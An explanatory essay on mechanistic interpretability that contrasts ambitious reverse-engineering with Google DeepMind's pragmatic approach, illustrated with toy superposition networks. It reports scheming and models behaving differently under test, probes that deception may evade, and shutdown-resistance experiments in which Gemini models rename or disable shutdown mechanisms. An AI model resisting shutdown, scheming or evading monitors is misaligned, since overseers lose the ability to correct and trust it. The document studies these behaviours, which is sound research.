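# Ambitious reverse-engineering of neural networks as a long-term bet

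## What it means to reverse-engineer a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's weights and activations to explain its behaviour. Some researchers in the field pursue ambitious reverse-engineering, which means trying to explain completely, or nearly so, how a network computes its outputs. Reverse-engineering is needed because developers design a training process, and that process produces the network's abilities without anyone specifying the steps behind them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes reverse-engineering as three steps that are much the same for an engine, a computer program or a neural network: breaking the system into simpler parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and testing those hypotheses.

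### Why the weights are not an explanation

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes on the result, usually after a small adjustment. A common adjustment, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights (also called parameters) stay fixed once training ends. The activations are the numbers the neurons produce, and they change with each input. A large language model has billions of weights, and anyone who has the file that stores them can read them all.

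Reading a network's weights explains surprisingly little, even when the network is tiny. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small networks meant as test cases. One of them has ten weights. It reads two numbers, one after the other, and must give the position of the second-largest, which with two numbers is the smaller. ARC also provides a version with weights set by hand that is always correct. Its weights are +1 and −1 from the input to the two neurons; −1, +1, +1, −1 between the neurons from one step to the next; and +1, −1, −1, +1 from the neurons to the two output scores.

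Few people could tell from that list that the network compares two numbers, but some algebra shows that it does. If the inputs are x and y, the neurons hold ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) after the first step, and the difference between those is always x. After the second step they hold ReLU(y − x) and ReLU(x − y). The output scores are then y − x for the first position and x − y for the second. With inputs 3 and 5, the neurons hold 3 and 0, then 2 and 0, and the scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position. The ten weights contain the same information as the explanation "it subtracts one number from the other", but in a form that is hard to understand.

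The trained version of this network has messier weights, but ARC could still work out from them that it errs about once in 13,000 tries. The largest network that ARC's researchers think they "more-or-less" fully understand has 32 weights. The next one they spent substantial effort on has 432 weights and 16 neurons, and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They found roles for five of the neurons. For example, one roughly holds the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Most of the other eleven have dense connections that the researchers could not make sense of.

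### Three features in two neurons

Many neurons respond to several different things, which makes individual neurons hard to use as the basic units of analysis. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) calls these neurons polysemantic and describes one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections, and nobody can interpret those separately.

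Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a property of the input or of the model's processing that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of neurons. This definition of a feature is loose, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* without committing to any. Using directions lets a layer store more features than it has neurons. This is called superposition, and it causes single neurons to respond to unrelated things.

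A toy network like those Elhage and colleagues trained shows how this works. It must store three features, say "dog", "car" and "boat", in two neurons and then recover them. When the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with "dog" stored as the pair of activations (1, 0), "car" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "boat" as (−0.5, −0.87). If several features are present, their pairs add up. To recover a feature, the network multiplies each neuron's activation by the corresponding number in that feature's pair, adds the products and applies a ReLU.

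| Present in the input | Two neurons | Scores for dog, car, boat | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| car | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| boat | −0.5, −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| dog and car | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the network reconstructs it perfectly, because the unwanted scores are negative and the ReLU sets them to zero. When two are present, it reconstructs each at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel out, and the output is the same as for an empty picture. Neither neuron means much by itself. For example, neuron 1 is at 0.5 when a dog is present at half strength, and also when a dog and a car are both present at full strength.

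Whether the triangle gives a lower error than dedicated neurons depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is either absent or fully present, independently of the others, and is present one time in twenty. The triangle's average squared error is then about 0.004. A network that gives "dog" and "car" a neuron each and ignores "boat" has an average error of 0.05, more than ten times as large. If each feature is present nine times in ten, the triangle has the larger error, about 2.3 compared with 0.9 for dedicated neurons. (These figures leave out the constant offset that the networks in the paper also learn.) Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained networks. With common features, the networks stored only as many as they had room for, and superposition appeared as the features became rarer. Superposition never gave an advantage in networks without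 the ReLU.

They also defined each feature's share of a dimension as the squared length of its direction divided by the sum of all the features' squared overlaps with that direction, including its own. In the triangle, each feature's share is 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds, so the three features together use up exactly two neurons.

The same tradeoff probably applies to language models on a much larger scale. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Much of what a language model learns is also rare. Elhage and colleagues note that language models have information about several of the paper's own authors, whose names presumably make up less than one in a million tokens (the words and word fragments that models process). But they call it "very unclear" which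 of their results from toy models carry over to real ones.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The toy network is a small circuit that stores and recovers features. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues traced a circuit in which a neuron detects cars from windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, rather than keeping a dedicated car neuron. This does little harm as long as dogs and cars seldom appear together.

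### The basic tools

Ablation means removing a component, or replacing it with an average value, to see what depends on it. Setting neuron 2 of the toy network to zero leaves "dog" intact and makes "car" and "boat" indistinguishable.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a property, such as whether a picture contains a dog. Probes can mislead. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives the example of a layer that has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes but no dog-head detector yet. A probe will still find a "dog detector" there because the parts predict the whole so well.

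A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a network's activations to change its behaviour. Adding (1, 0) to the toy network's neurons makes it output "dog" for an empty picture. If the picture contains a car, the same addition also halves the "car" output, an example of the side effects that superposition causes.

All of these start from a component or property that someone has already picked. Researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to search for features without choosing them in advance. An SAE is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Given many pairs of activations from the toy network, a successful SAE would return the three directions of the triangle, but a person would still have to work out that they stand for dogs, cars and boats.

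### Four meanings of complete understanding

Advocates of ambitious reverse-engineering acknowledge that they have not precisely defined its goal. In the personal essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, OpenAI researcher Gao (2025) describes the goal as fully understanding how neural networks work, but grants that there is no watertight definition of full understanding. The phrase has at least four meanings, and researchers could achieve one without achieving the others.

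The first is that every component has a label. This is already very demanding for a real model, since the list must leave nothing out. Elhage and colleagues want such a list because it would let researchers make claims about a model as a whole. They hope for claims such as "no deception feature takes part in these circuits". They don't expect to find a model with no deception feature at all, because any model that represents the world will represent unpleasant parts of it. Labels alone aren't enough to support the claims they hope for. In the toy network, someone could label all three directions correctly and would still expect a picture with a dog, a car and a boat to produce all three outputs, when in fact it produces none.

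An explanation of every behaviour must also account for that blank output, which occurs because the three directions sum to zero. Sharkey and colleagues lean towards this standard. They define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, though they also count other practical goals, such as better control. ARC has the most exact version. It treats an explanation as an estimate of the network's performance, deduced from the network's structure rather than from trying out examples. It then adds up, in bits, the coincidences the deduction relied on and how much of the performance remains surprising afterwards. Understanding is full when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the weights.

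For the trained ten-weight network, the count is about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for comparisons between coefficients, and 22 for two near-equalities that hold to about one part in 2,000. ARC thinks this plausibly matches what training put into the network. ARC reached this count by checking cases one by one, a method it would not accept for a much deeper network because the number of cases grows exponentially with depth, and the "explanation" would soon be far longer than the weights.

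A third meaning requires only that people be able to answer any specific question about the network given enough time, without holding the whole network in their heads. A commenter under Gao's essay rejects this version, arguing that answering a question perfectly requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network overturns the answer, which brings back all the detail one had hoped to skip. This seems right for questions about what a network will ever or never do. It has less force for questions about what happened on one particular input, where a researcher can at least follow the activations that occurred. The commenter falls back on answers that are more robust than those from other methods but fall short of proof, then asks why anyone would still call that ambitious.

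The last meaning is a description good enough to replace the model, or a part of it. This meaning has the advantage of being testable. Olah and colleagues tested their theory of how the curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1 work by setting all the weights by hand according to the theory, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. Gao proposes a similar test for features, in which researchers write an explanation of when a feature activates, replace the real activations with the ones the explanation predicts, and check whether the model still performs as well.

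But a replacement can pass and still be wrong. The description "the toy network outputs whatever is in the picture" has a low average squared error, the same 0.004 as before, when each feature appears one time in twenty. Yet it fails completely on pictures with all three objects, which are about one in 8,000. A replacement can also do the same task in a different way from the original network. ARC built by hand a 22-neuron network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 99% accuracy, better than the trained 432-weight network it was studying, but could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the handmade one. As an explanation of the trained network, the handmade one lacks faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the network actually computes.

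Which meaning matters depends on what the understanding is for. Olah would like to be able to make claims such as "a model will never lie", and notes that these concern the worst case, on inputs unlike those in training. A replacement that does well on average is weak evidence for such a claim, but it may be enough for someone who wants to fix a common error.

### From vision models to sparse autoencoders

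Olah began trying to explain neurons in terms of their weights in 2018, and the programme took shape in March 2020 with *Zoom In*, which he and his colleagues published while at OpenAI. *Zoom In* made three claims, which it called speculative: that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits which people can study rigorously, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. If the third claim is mostly false, researchers have to start again with each important model rather than carry over work from earlier ones. Olah and colleagues supported the first two claims with thousands of hours spent looking at individual neurons, but they had only anecdotal evidence for the third, such as curve detectors that turned up in several vision models.

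Researchers then turned to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A team at Anthropic that included Olah studied transformers with one or two layers and found a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Another group trained a small transformer to do modular addition (clock arithmetic) and found that it had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which Sharkey and colleagues note people understood only in retrospect. In 2022 a third team published a circuit for one simple language behaviour in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. Gao describes the circuit as very complex for what it does. It includes over two dozen attention heads (the components that move information between positions in a text) and leaves out the rest of the network.

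Superposition was the main obstacle, since neurons with one clean meaning seem to be rare in language models. Elhage and colleagues saw three ways around it: train models that have no superposition, find the feature directions in ordinary models after training, or combine the two. The first is easy in toy networks, where a penalty on activity removes superposition but reduces performance somewhat. In a large model, the loss of performance looked likely to be high. Much of the field took the second route. In 2023 one team trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, and another trained them on models about the size of GPT-2. In 2024 Anthropic scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. Each time, the SAEs found many features that people could interpret but reproduced the activations only in part. By December 2025 Google DeepMind's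 interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems, as Nanda (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

People who still pursue the ambitious goal mostly describe it as a bet. The benefit would be large, because a complete account of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) would let people check directly for dangerous mechanisms, including ones nobody had thought to test for. The odds of success are unknown. Olah wrote in 2023 that the plan "has a significant chance of not working", and Gao allows that full understanding might not even be possible. Interpretability researchers also face a deadline they don't control. Olah observed that AI seemed to be on an exponential trend, and that interpretability might have to use AI itself to keep up. Much of the benefit may be lost if the account of a model arrives only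 after people have had to decide whether to trust that model's successors with most of the important work.

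## The case for aiming at complete understanding

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which gives Gao's own opinion rather than OpenAI's, responds to the objection that less ambitious methods give more immediate value. Gao argues that understanding is still worth pursuing because it can show what a model is doing when its behaviour fits several explanations, and can tell people whether a safety method will keep working on future models. Other researchers argue that even a huge network may be organised enough for people to understand, and that breakthroughs seldom come from planning for impact. These arguments mostly support understanding networks far better than people do now, and give much less support to the goal of understanding them completely.

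### Telling apart models that behave alike

Gao's main example is scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. A scheming model has a reason to behave well whenever it might be under test, so behavioural tests may reveal very little. Suppose an honest model always passes a type of test and a scheming one passes 99% of the time. Each independent pass lowers the odds that a model is scheming by 1%, so it takes 69 passes to halve them. If the scheming model also always passes, the tests can't distinguish it from an honest one, however many are run.

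Gao compares this with two ways of finding faults in software. In print-statement debugging, a programmer adds lines that print a few values while the program runs, guesses what went wrong and tries again. Each run yields only a few bits of information, which can add up to a misleading picture. A debugger pauses the program and lets the programmer inspect its state. Gao says that people who start using one suddenly notice many wrong assumptions they hadn't known they were making.

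The debugger analogy is incomplete. Researchers can already pause a network anywhere and read every activation, but a debugger also shows which named variable each number belongs to and which line of human-written code is running. A network has no such names until someone works them out, and features and circuits would have to provide them.

How much of a model researchers need to understand depends on the question. To show that a model is scheming, it's enough to find one mechanism that does it. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, made a similar case in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021), a response to a funder's call for interpretability research. He worried about a model that behaves well in training only because people are watching. He thought a "reasonably complete story" of how the model thinks would reveal this, but also that partial understanding could clear up a lot.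 A later case, in which researchers had a very incomplete understanding of the model, supports him. As Nanda recounts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests until researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, after which the rate was about 8%.

Showing that a model is not scheming is much harder, because the mechanism could be in whatever part nobody has explained. Explaining 99% of a model doesn't make it 99% likely to be safe, so ruling out scheming does require complete or nearly complete understanding.

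### Knowing why a safety method works

Gao also expects AGI (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) to look very different from current models, and so prefers knowledge that will still apply to it. Using a safety method without knowing why it works is like fixing broken software by switching vaguely relevant settings until the problem goes away. The fix may stop working at any time. People who understood the model deeply would have a better idea of which changes might break the method, or would at least get a warning first.

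Suppose a developer wants to build a dog alarm from the toy network that stores "dog", "car" and "boat" in two neurons. In trials, neuron 1 is above 0.25 whenever a picture contains a dog, so the developer uses that as the threshold. The alarm is right for seven of the eight possible combinations of objects, but it misses the dog when all three are present because their directions cancel out. If each object appears in one picture in twenty, a test on 1,000 random pictures has only about a 12% chance of including that combination. If pictures later become more crowded, so that each object appears half the time, the alarm misses a quarter of the dogs. Anyone who knew the three objects' directions could have predicted this without seeing a crowded picture.

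This prediction required knowing everything that could interfere with the alarm. In the toy network that means all the features, but the developer of a language model could presumably ignore some things, such as how it conjugates French verbs. But superposition lets a great many features interfere slightly with any one direction, so it may be hard to know in advance what is safe to ignore. Gao's argument therefore seems to show that we need much more understanding than anyone has now, but not obviously that we need complete understanding.

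A complete account of one network might be the wrong target if the aim is to prepare for different ones. If the next toy network has three neurons, each object can have its own neuron and the old list of directions is useless, but the general finding that rare features tend to share neurons still applies. Olah hopes that specific features will also recur across many models, so that researchers could compile something like a periodic table of them and use each entry as a starting point for understanding future models. Nanda accepts that fundamental science looks better if transformative AI is very unlike today's language models, but says it's hard to tell which findings will transfer, and that many of the field's findings don't transfer well.

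A commenter on Gao's essay makes a related argument about the limits of pragmatic methods, many of which find a signal of bad behaviour and then optimise against it. If developers penalise a model whenever a probe detects deception, training may remove the deception or only move it to directions the probe doesn't read. The commenter thinks ambitious interpretability could ultimately achieve much more, because researchers could correct the fault at its root and because a deep explanation may be harder to evade. Christiano is less sure that evasion would be harder. He expects training to find ways to hide any thoughts that developers penalise, and doesn't know whether interpretability techniques will ever be strong enough to withstand this, though he would still value the warnings they give. Correcting a fault at its root requires understanding that fault, but making evasion hard probably requires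 understanding far more of the model, since the behaviour could move to any part that remains unexplained.

### How a huge network might become manageable

A complete account of a frontier model would be little use if it were too large for anyone to work with. *Interpretability Dreams*, which Olah called "extremely speculative and uncertain", describes how people might manage an account that large.

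Olah argues that researchers look for features because there are far fewer of them than possible states. If a layer has 100 features and each is either on or off, studying the features is feasible, while the layer's roughly 10³⁰ possible states are far too many to study one by one. But a large language model has millions of neurons and probably many more features than that, so even the list of features is too long. Olah hopes to simplify the problem again by finding structure among the features, just as people can understand a large database if its entries follow a scheme.

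He had some evidence for such structure. In vision models, features often form families whose members differ only in orientation, size or hue, and the weights between them follow the same pattern. Language models his team studied seemed to have neurons for a particular token in a particular language. A thousand tokens in fifty languages would make 50,000 features, but a single rule with two variables could describe them all.

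The weights may also show which features belong together. When researchers trained vision models with separate branches, related neurons ended up in the same branch, like specialised regions in a brain. This pattern did not hold in later layers, probably because of superposition. In a small experiment, the weights of a model without branches showed a similar grouping, with neurons arranged along several axes. Olah expects language models to have similar structure, but thinks superposition hides it.

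If Olah is right, nobody would need to think about a whole network feature by feature. Mathematicians don't usually argue from axioms, and programmers don't usually think in machine instructions, but both can go down to that level to check a claim. Features and circuits could be a similar foundation for simpler descriptions of a network, and could also show where those descriptions fail. The ideal gas law works until the gas condenses into a liquid, and it takes a theory of molecules to predict when that will happen. Olah's example from neural networks is the mechanism that copies whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. When it forms during training, it can cause a visible bump in the model's error curve.

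This argument shows that complete understanding is feasible only if the structure covers almost everything. Nanda doubts that it does. He thinks networks have some legible structure that drives the main aspects of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. In his view, recent successes came from the legible part, and researchers have made little progress on the tail. Families and regions might then organise only the features that were already easiest to understand, but a claim that a model will never lie also depends on the rest.

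Christiano also expected many neurons to be "complicated messes" that people could understand only one aspect at a time. He still called full understanding a good aspirational goal, because researchers could try to replace a messy piece of a network with an algorithm that people understand and that performs equally well. The best attempt he knew of was the handmade version of InceptionV1's curve detectors. Setting the original detectors' activations to zero reduced accuracy by 3.3%, and the handmade version recovered half of that loss. He considered this result preliminary. The sample was small enough that much of the effect could have been noise, and a crude approximation might also recover half. He advised researchers to finish reverse-engineering the curve detectors before moving on, and not to worry yet about whether their methods would scale. He thought the bottleneck was that they almost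 never understood any part of a network well, however small.

### Whether planning for impact prevents breakthroughs

Nanda asks researchers to start from a problem that matters for AGI going well, to consider their comparative advantage, and to prefer work that pays off within about ten years. A long comment on LessWrong, where his essay appeared, objected to this way of choosing research. The commenter, whom other participants call Richard, is apparently the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo. He argued that it steers people away from important scientific contributions, which often come from open-ended curiosity. In what he called a provocative version of the claim, he asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them, and considering only plans that would work within ten years.

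David Bau, who runs an academic interpretability lab, made a similar argument to a conference workshop. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) uses the example of Galileo. Venetian glassmakers were already making spectacles, which were extremely useful, when Galileo built a telescope that magnified twentyfold and showed the Venetian Senate distant ships. The senators doubled his salary. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, where there was no practical reason to look, and found the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that this wasn't idle curiosity, since Galileo hoped to help answer the great questions of his time. Bau agreed and added background about Copernicus.

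A participant called Rohin replied to Ngo. He is apparently Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's AGI safety team and whom Nanda credits with reaching many of the essay's conclusions earlier. He wrote that the "vast, vast majority" of progress comes from what Ngo had called marginalist approaches, so people who think such approaches can succeed should generally favour them.

Ngo then withdrew the word "marginalist" and distinguished engineering from science. He used "engineering" for attempts to make models more aligned (closer to what people intend) without necessarily learning anything deep, and "science" for work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and whose success people could recognise in advance. He counted ambitious interpretability as science and pragmatic interpretability as nominally engineering, though he feared the pragmatic kind would drift into gathering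 evidence to convince politicians and company leaders. Shah repeated his claim with "engineering" in place of "marginalist", and pointed out that engineering in this sense includes much of what most people call science.

Ngo and Shah still disagreed about how to treat research that might backfire. Ngo thinks people have to attempt something principled for their contribution to be robustly positive. Mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations (the theory of how idealised agents reason and choose) are roughly the only parts of AI safety he is confident are good. Shah thinks almost any part of the field, including the scientific parts, has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but that engineering work as a whole still substantially reduces expected risk. Another commenter questioned whether curiosity is safe, since it had driven most AI progress until commercial incentives took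 over.

Neither side offers much evidence. Newton and Darwin are famous because they succeeded, so their cases don't show how many equally curious people found nothing. Shah could be right that most progress is incremental even if a few unplanned discoveries matter more than all the rest. Nanda grants that the objection about breakthroughs "might be true" and wants some of the field to do curiosity-driven work. He thinks too many people already do it because they enjoy it, but finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering in particular is overcrowded.

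Even if Ngo is right, his argument supports research driven by curiosity, which is different from aiming at complete understanding. Someone who sets out to explain every part of a network has a fixed goal and usually an explanation of how reaching it will help, and Gao adds that progress towards it is measurable. Darwin is also an awkward example to use in support of complete understanding, because he worked out natural selection without knowing how heredity worked. Olah himself notes that people studied inherited traits before anyone discovered the role of DNA.

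### Whether partial understanding is still ambitious

The commenter who considers complete understanding unattainable sees little reason to call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic if researchers accept answers short of proof. The commenter used to be more optimistic that such answers could be far more robust than those from pragmatic methods, but now thinks two properties of real networks make this hard. One is self-repair, in which other components compensate when researchers ablate one of them. If a component contributes ten units to the right answer and the others add seven more once it's gone, the ablation makes it look as if it contributed only three. The other is negative heads, which are attention heads that lower the score of the answer the rest of the network promotes.

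The commenter likes most of the research called ambitious and thinks much of it is more likely than other work to apply to very different future systems, but objects to justifying research by the benefits of something that is probably impossible.

Researchers may still differ in how they judge partial results. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 forum post, treats understanding a model and improving a metric as separate standards of success, and asks researchers to be honest about which one they are using. Its example is a tool trained to answer questions about a model's activations, which may be useful even though it sometimes reports reasoning that the activations don't contain. On this view, researchers with an incomplete explanation are still ambitious if they judge it by its faithfulness. Nanda rejects the separate standard and wants ambitious work to show its value on tasks,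 like all other work. An earlier dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, accepts work that is immediately useful or that tests the core ambitious hopes. It advises against scaling up mediocre results to bigger models, which does neither.

A mathematician commenting on Gao's essay raises a possibility between partial and complete understanding. Researchers might explain each small region of a model's inputs separately, until the regions cover all the relevant data, without finding one explanation that holds everywhere. They could then find many faults and predict when a safety method will fail on known kinds of input, but they couldn't establish what the model will never do, because that claim also covers inputs outside the regions studied.

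## The case for pragmatic interpretability

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to aim to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. By July 2025 Nanda, who runs the team, no longer saw a way to understand AI models deeply and reliably before competition pushes companies to deploy human-level systems, according to podcast host Rob Wiblin's summary of their interview that month. Nanda had gone from seeing interpretability as a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". In his December essay, he turned this judgement into a research strategy called pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers use whatever method solves a concrete safety problem and judge progress by results on tasks.

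### What the team gave up

Nanda's team has given up on complete reverse-engineering, but he thinks AGI can go well without it. One reason for the change was disappointing progress, by his own team and by others. Another was that recent models do things worth studying directly that researchers could previously only theorise about, such as noticing when they are being tested.

He thinks the next researcher choosing a project is more likely to have an impact by working on safety problems in current models than on ambitious reverse-engineering. This could be true even if everyone now doing ambitious work should continue. He calls that work one bet among several, doesn't claim that it is useless or should stop, and can't rule out that it would succeed with more time and investment.

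The team also chose goals that partial understanding can meet. In a companion essay published the same day, Google DeepMind describes the aim as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". Suppose a model adds a security hole to important monitoring code. To find out whether it was scheming or confused, researchers need evidence about one hypothesis and one event, not proof that the model would never scheme. The team grants that this is an easier problem. Solving it leaves open what to do about a model that seems aligned but might be deceiving researchers, which is where Gao's argument for ambitious work starts.

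### From a safety goal to a proxy task

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week, Nanda (2025) describes choosing problems through a series of filters. He starts with everything the team could do to help AGI go well and keeps whatever seems critical. He then narrows these to what interpretability researchers can do better than others, and then to what they can study on today's models.

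Researchers should aim for a "North Star", Nanda's term for an intermediate goal that would really help, such as stopping future models from acting differently when tested. They can't experiment on future models, so they also need a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the goal. Nanda considers a proxy task good if success on it would convince the researchers that they had come closer to the goal.

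For example, two researchers he supervised wanted to give developers more control over fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) when the data contain a misleading cue that nobody can remove. A capable model might, for instance, notice hints in all its training examples that it is in training. For their proxy task, the researchers used data in which every example contained a misleading cue, and tried to stop a model from learning the cue without changing the data. After several ideas failed, they succeeded by ablating the directions for unwanted concepts during training.

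Success on a proxy task can be misleading. Nanda's example is a lie detector that only catches explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". If 90 of the 100 lies in a benchmark contain such an admission, the detector scores 90% and could still miss every lie from a model that deceives people strategically. He advises researchers to keep looking for ways a method could do well on the task without advancing the goal, and to replace the task when that happens.

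Once they have a task, researchers should try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), or using steering vectors and probes. They should develop something more complex only if these fail. Nanda thinks interpretability researchers, including his own team, are biased towards intellectually satisfying techniques. Sparse autoencoders, for instance, often performed worse than probes and steering vectors when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for. He also no longer believes that looking inside a model is inherently more rigorous than studying its behaviour.

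Researchers can also start from curiosity, without a task. Nanda asks them to begin somewhere that resembles future systems in important ways, set a time limit in advance (his team aims for two weeks), and then look for objective evidence that they have found something. If they find none, he would allow one time-limited extension. He wants the evidence to make sense outside interpretability. For example, "This feature seems to represent awareness of being tested" is weaker evidence than showing that a steering vector made from test-related prompts makes the model blackmail people more often.

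For example, in another project he supervised, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a base model with a version trained to reason, and found that their predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait". When made to write "Wait", the base model was decent at going back over its work. This suggested that reasoning training had mostly taught the model when to use abilities it already had. To test this, they let the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to decide when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. They thought of this task only after they had the hypothesis. Nanda allows this, which seems reasonable because the combined model could have failed.

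### Why Gemini resisted shutdown

Nanda's main example of starting simple is an investigation of shutdown resistance. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, reported experiments where some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems. The sabotage could have been a sign of a survival drive. Nanda told Wiblin that he thought it might be real, while his manager expected a boring explanation.

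Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes a modified version of Palisade's environment. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to run a command repeatedly to get maths problems, then submit all its answers at the end. On the third request, it received a message that the next request would shut it down, so continuing as instructed meant never submitting the answers. The team ran 1,000 episodes of each version and counted Gemini as compliant only if it immediately made the next request.

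| What Gemini was told | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

The 7% figure doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown 93% of the time, because it often tried to submit its answers early, save them or read the scripts instead. In the second version, though, it sometimes tried to rename the shutdown script or make it impossible to run.

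The researchers read Gemini's chain of thought to find out why. Whenever it failed to comply in the second version, it wrote that it needed to complete its task, or at least avoid losing its progress. In 89% of these cases, the chain of thought also expressed uncertainty about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The researchers suspected that the resistance came from confusion over which instruction took priority. They clarified this in the instructions, and the resistance disappeared. The same clarified instructions produced full compliance from OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The team ended its investigation there without using any tools for looking inside the model.

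The chain of thought alone would have been weak evidence, because models don't always write down what drives their answers. Nanda mentions models that change their answer about which of two elements has the higher atomic number when the question names the elements in a different order, and give a plausible argument each time. The explanation for Gemini is convincing because it predicted the effect of changing the prompt. However, the test changed more than one thing, since the third version also told Gemini to keep making requests (it had sometimes thought that accepting shutdown meant doing nothing). And 1,000 episodes without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

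The ambiguity explanation is less certain for other models. Palisade's strictest prompt also told models that allowing shutdown should take priority over any other instruction, yet OpenAI's reasoning models still often disobeyed. When Google DeepMind's researchers tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own environment, those prompts worked less well than the ones they had written themselves. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter instructions raised Grok 4's resistance from 93% to 97%, whereas ambiguity alone would predict a decrease. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. It confirms that wording matters a lot, but surprisingly, models obeyed less often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt (the standing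 instructions that come before the user's message).

Google DeepMind's researchers had not ruled out a mild preference for self-preservation, but they concluded that this environment was too sensitive to wording to measure one. Newer evidence is mixed. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts didn't stress the importance of the model's goal. But researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, who also left out such language, found that in 99.7% of trials Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another AI it had worked well with.

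A commenter on the Google DeepMind write-up objected that it had answered the wrong question. People worry about shutdown resistance, the commenter argued, because staying on is useful for almost any goal, and a smarter model will notice this more often. Gemini had reasoned this way, and a clear instruction had merely outweighed that reasoning. One of the investigators replied that reasoning about a particular task is different from a general tendency towards self-preservation, and that the results gave no additional evidence of such a tendency. The commenter thought this kind of reasoning would develop into the general tendency as models reason further ahead.

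They largely agree about what happened in the experiment. The investigation explained one behaviour well, but it doesn't show how strong the same reasoning will be in models trained much more on long tasks. It's also unclear whether anyone could have learned that by looking inside Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Short feedback loops and slow discoveries

Two premises support the team's approach, and Nanda thinks either is enough to justify some of it. The first is that the work should produce useful results within about ten years. He thinks AGI is likely enough to arrive in two to five years that he especially values work that would help in that time. The second is that research goes faster when researchers get frequent feedback, which he thinks would be true even if AGI were twenty years away. He argues that long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps, and that basic science without clear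 milestones is like "fumbling in the dark".

The second premise depends on whether good ideas show promise early. A researcher who gives each idea two weeks can try 50 ideas in about two years, while one who gives each idea six months would need 25 years. If one idea in 50 is good and two weeks are enough to recognise it, the two-week limit is better. But if the good idea looks no different from the others until the fifth month, a researcher with a two-week limit will drop it.

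Nanda grants that undirected science may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and says his team disagrees about how much to prioritise it. He describes the two-week limit as a point to decide deliberately whether to continue, and would allow longer for work such as developing new architectures, where results take more time.

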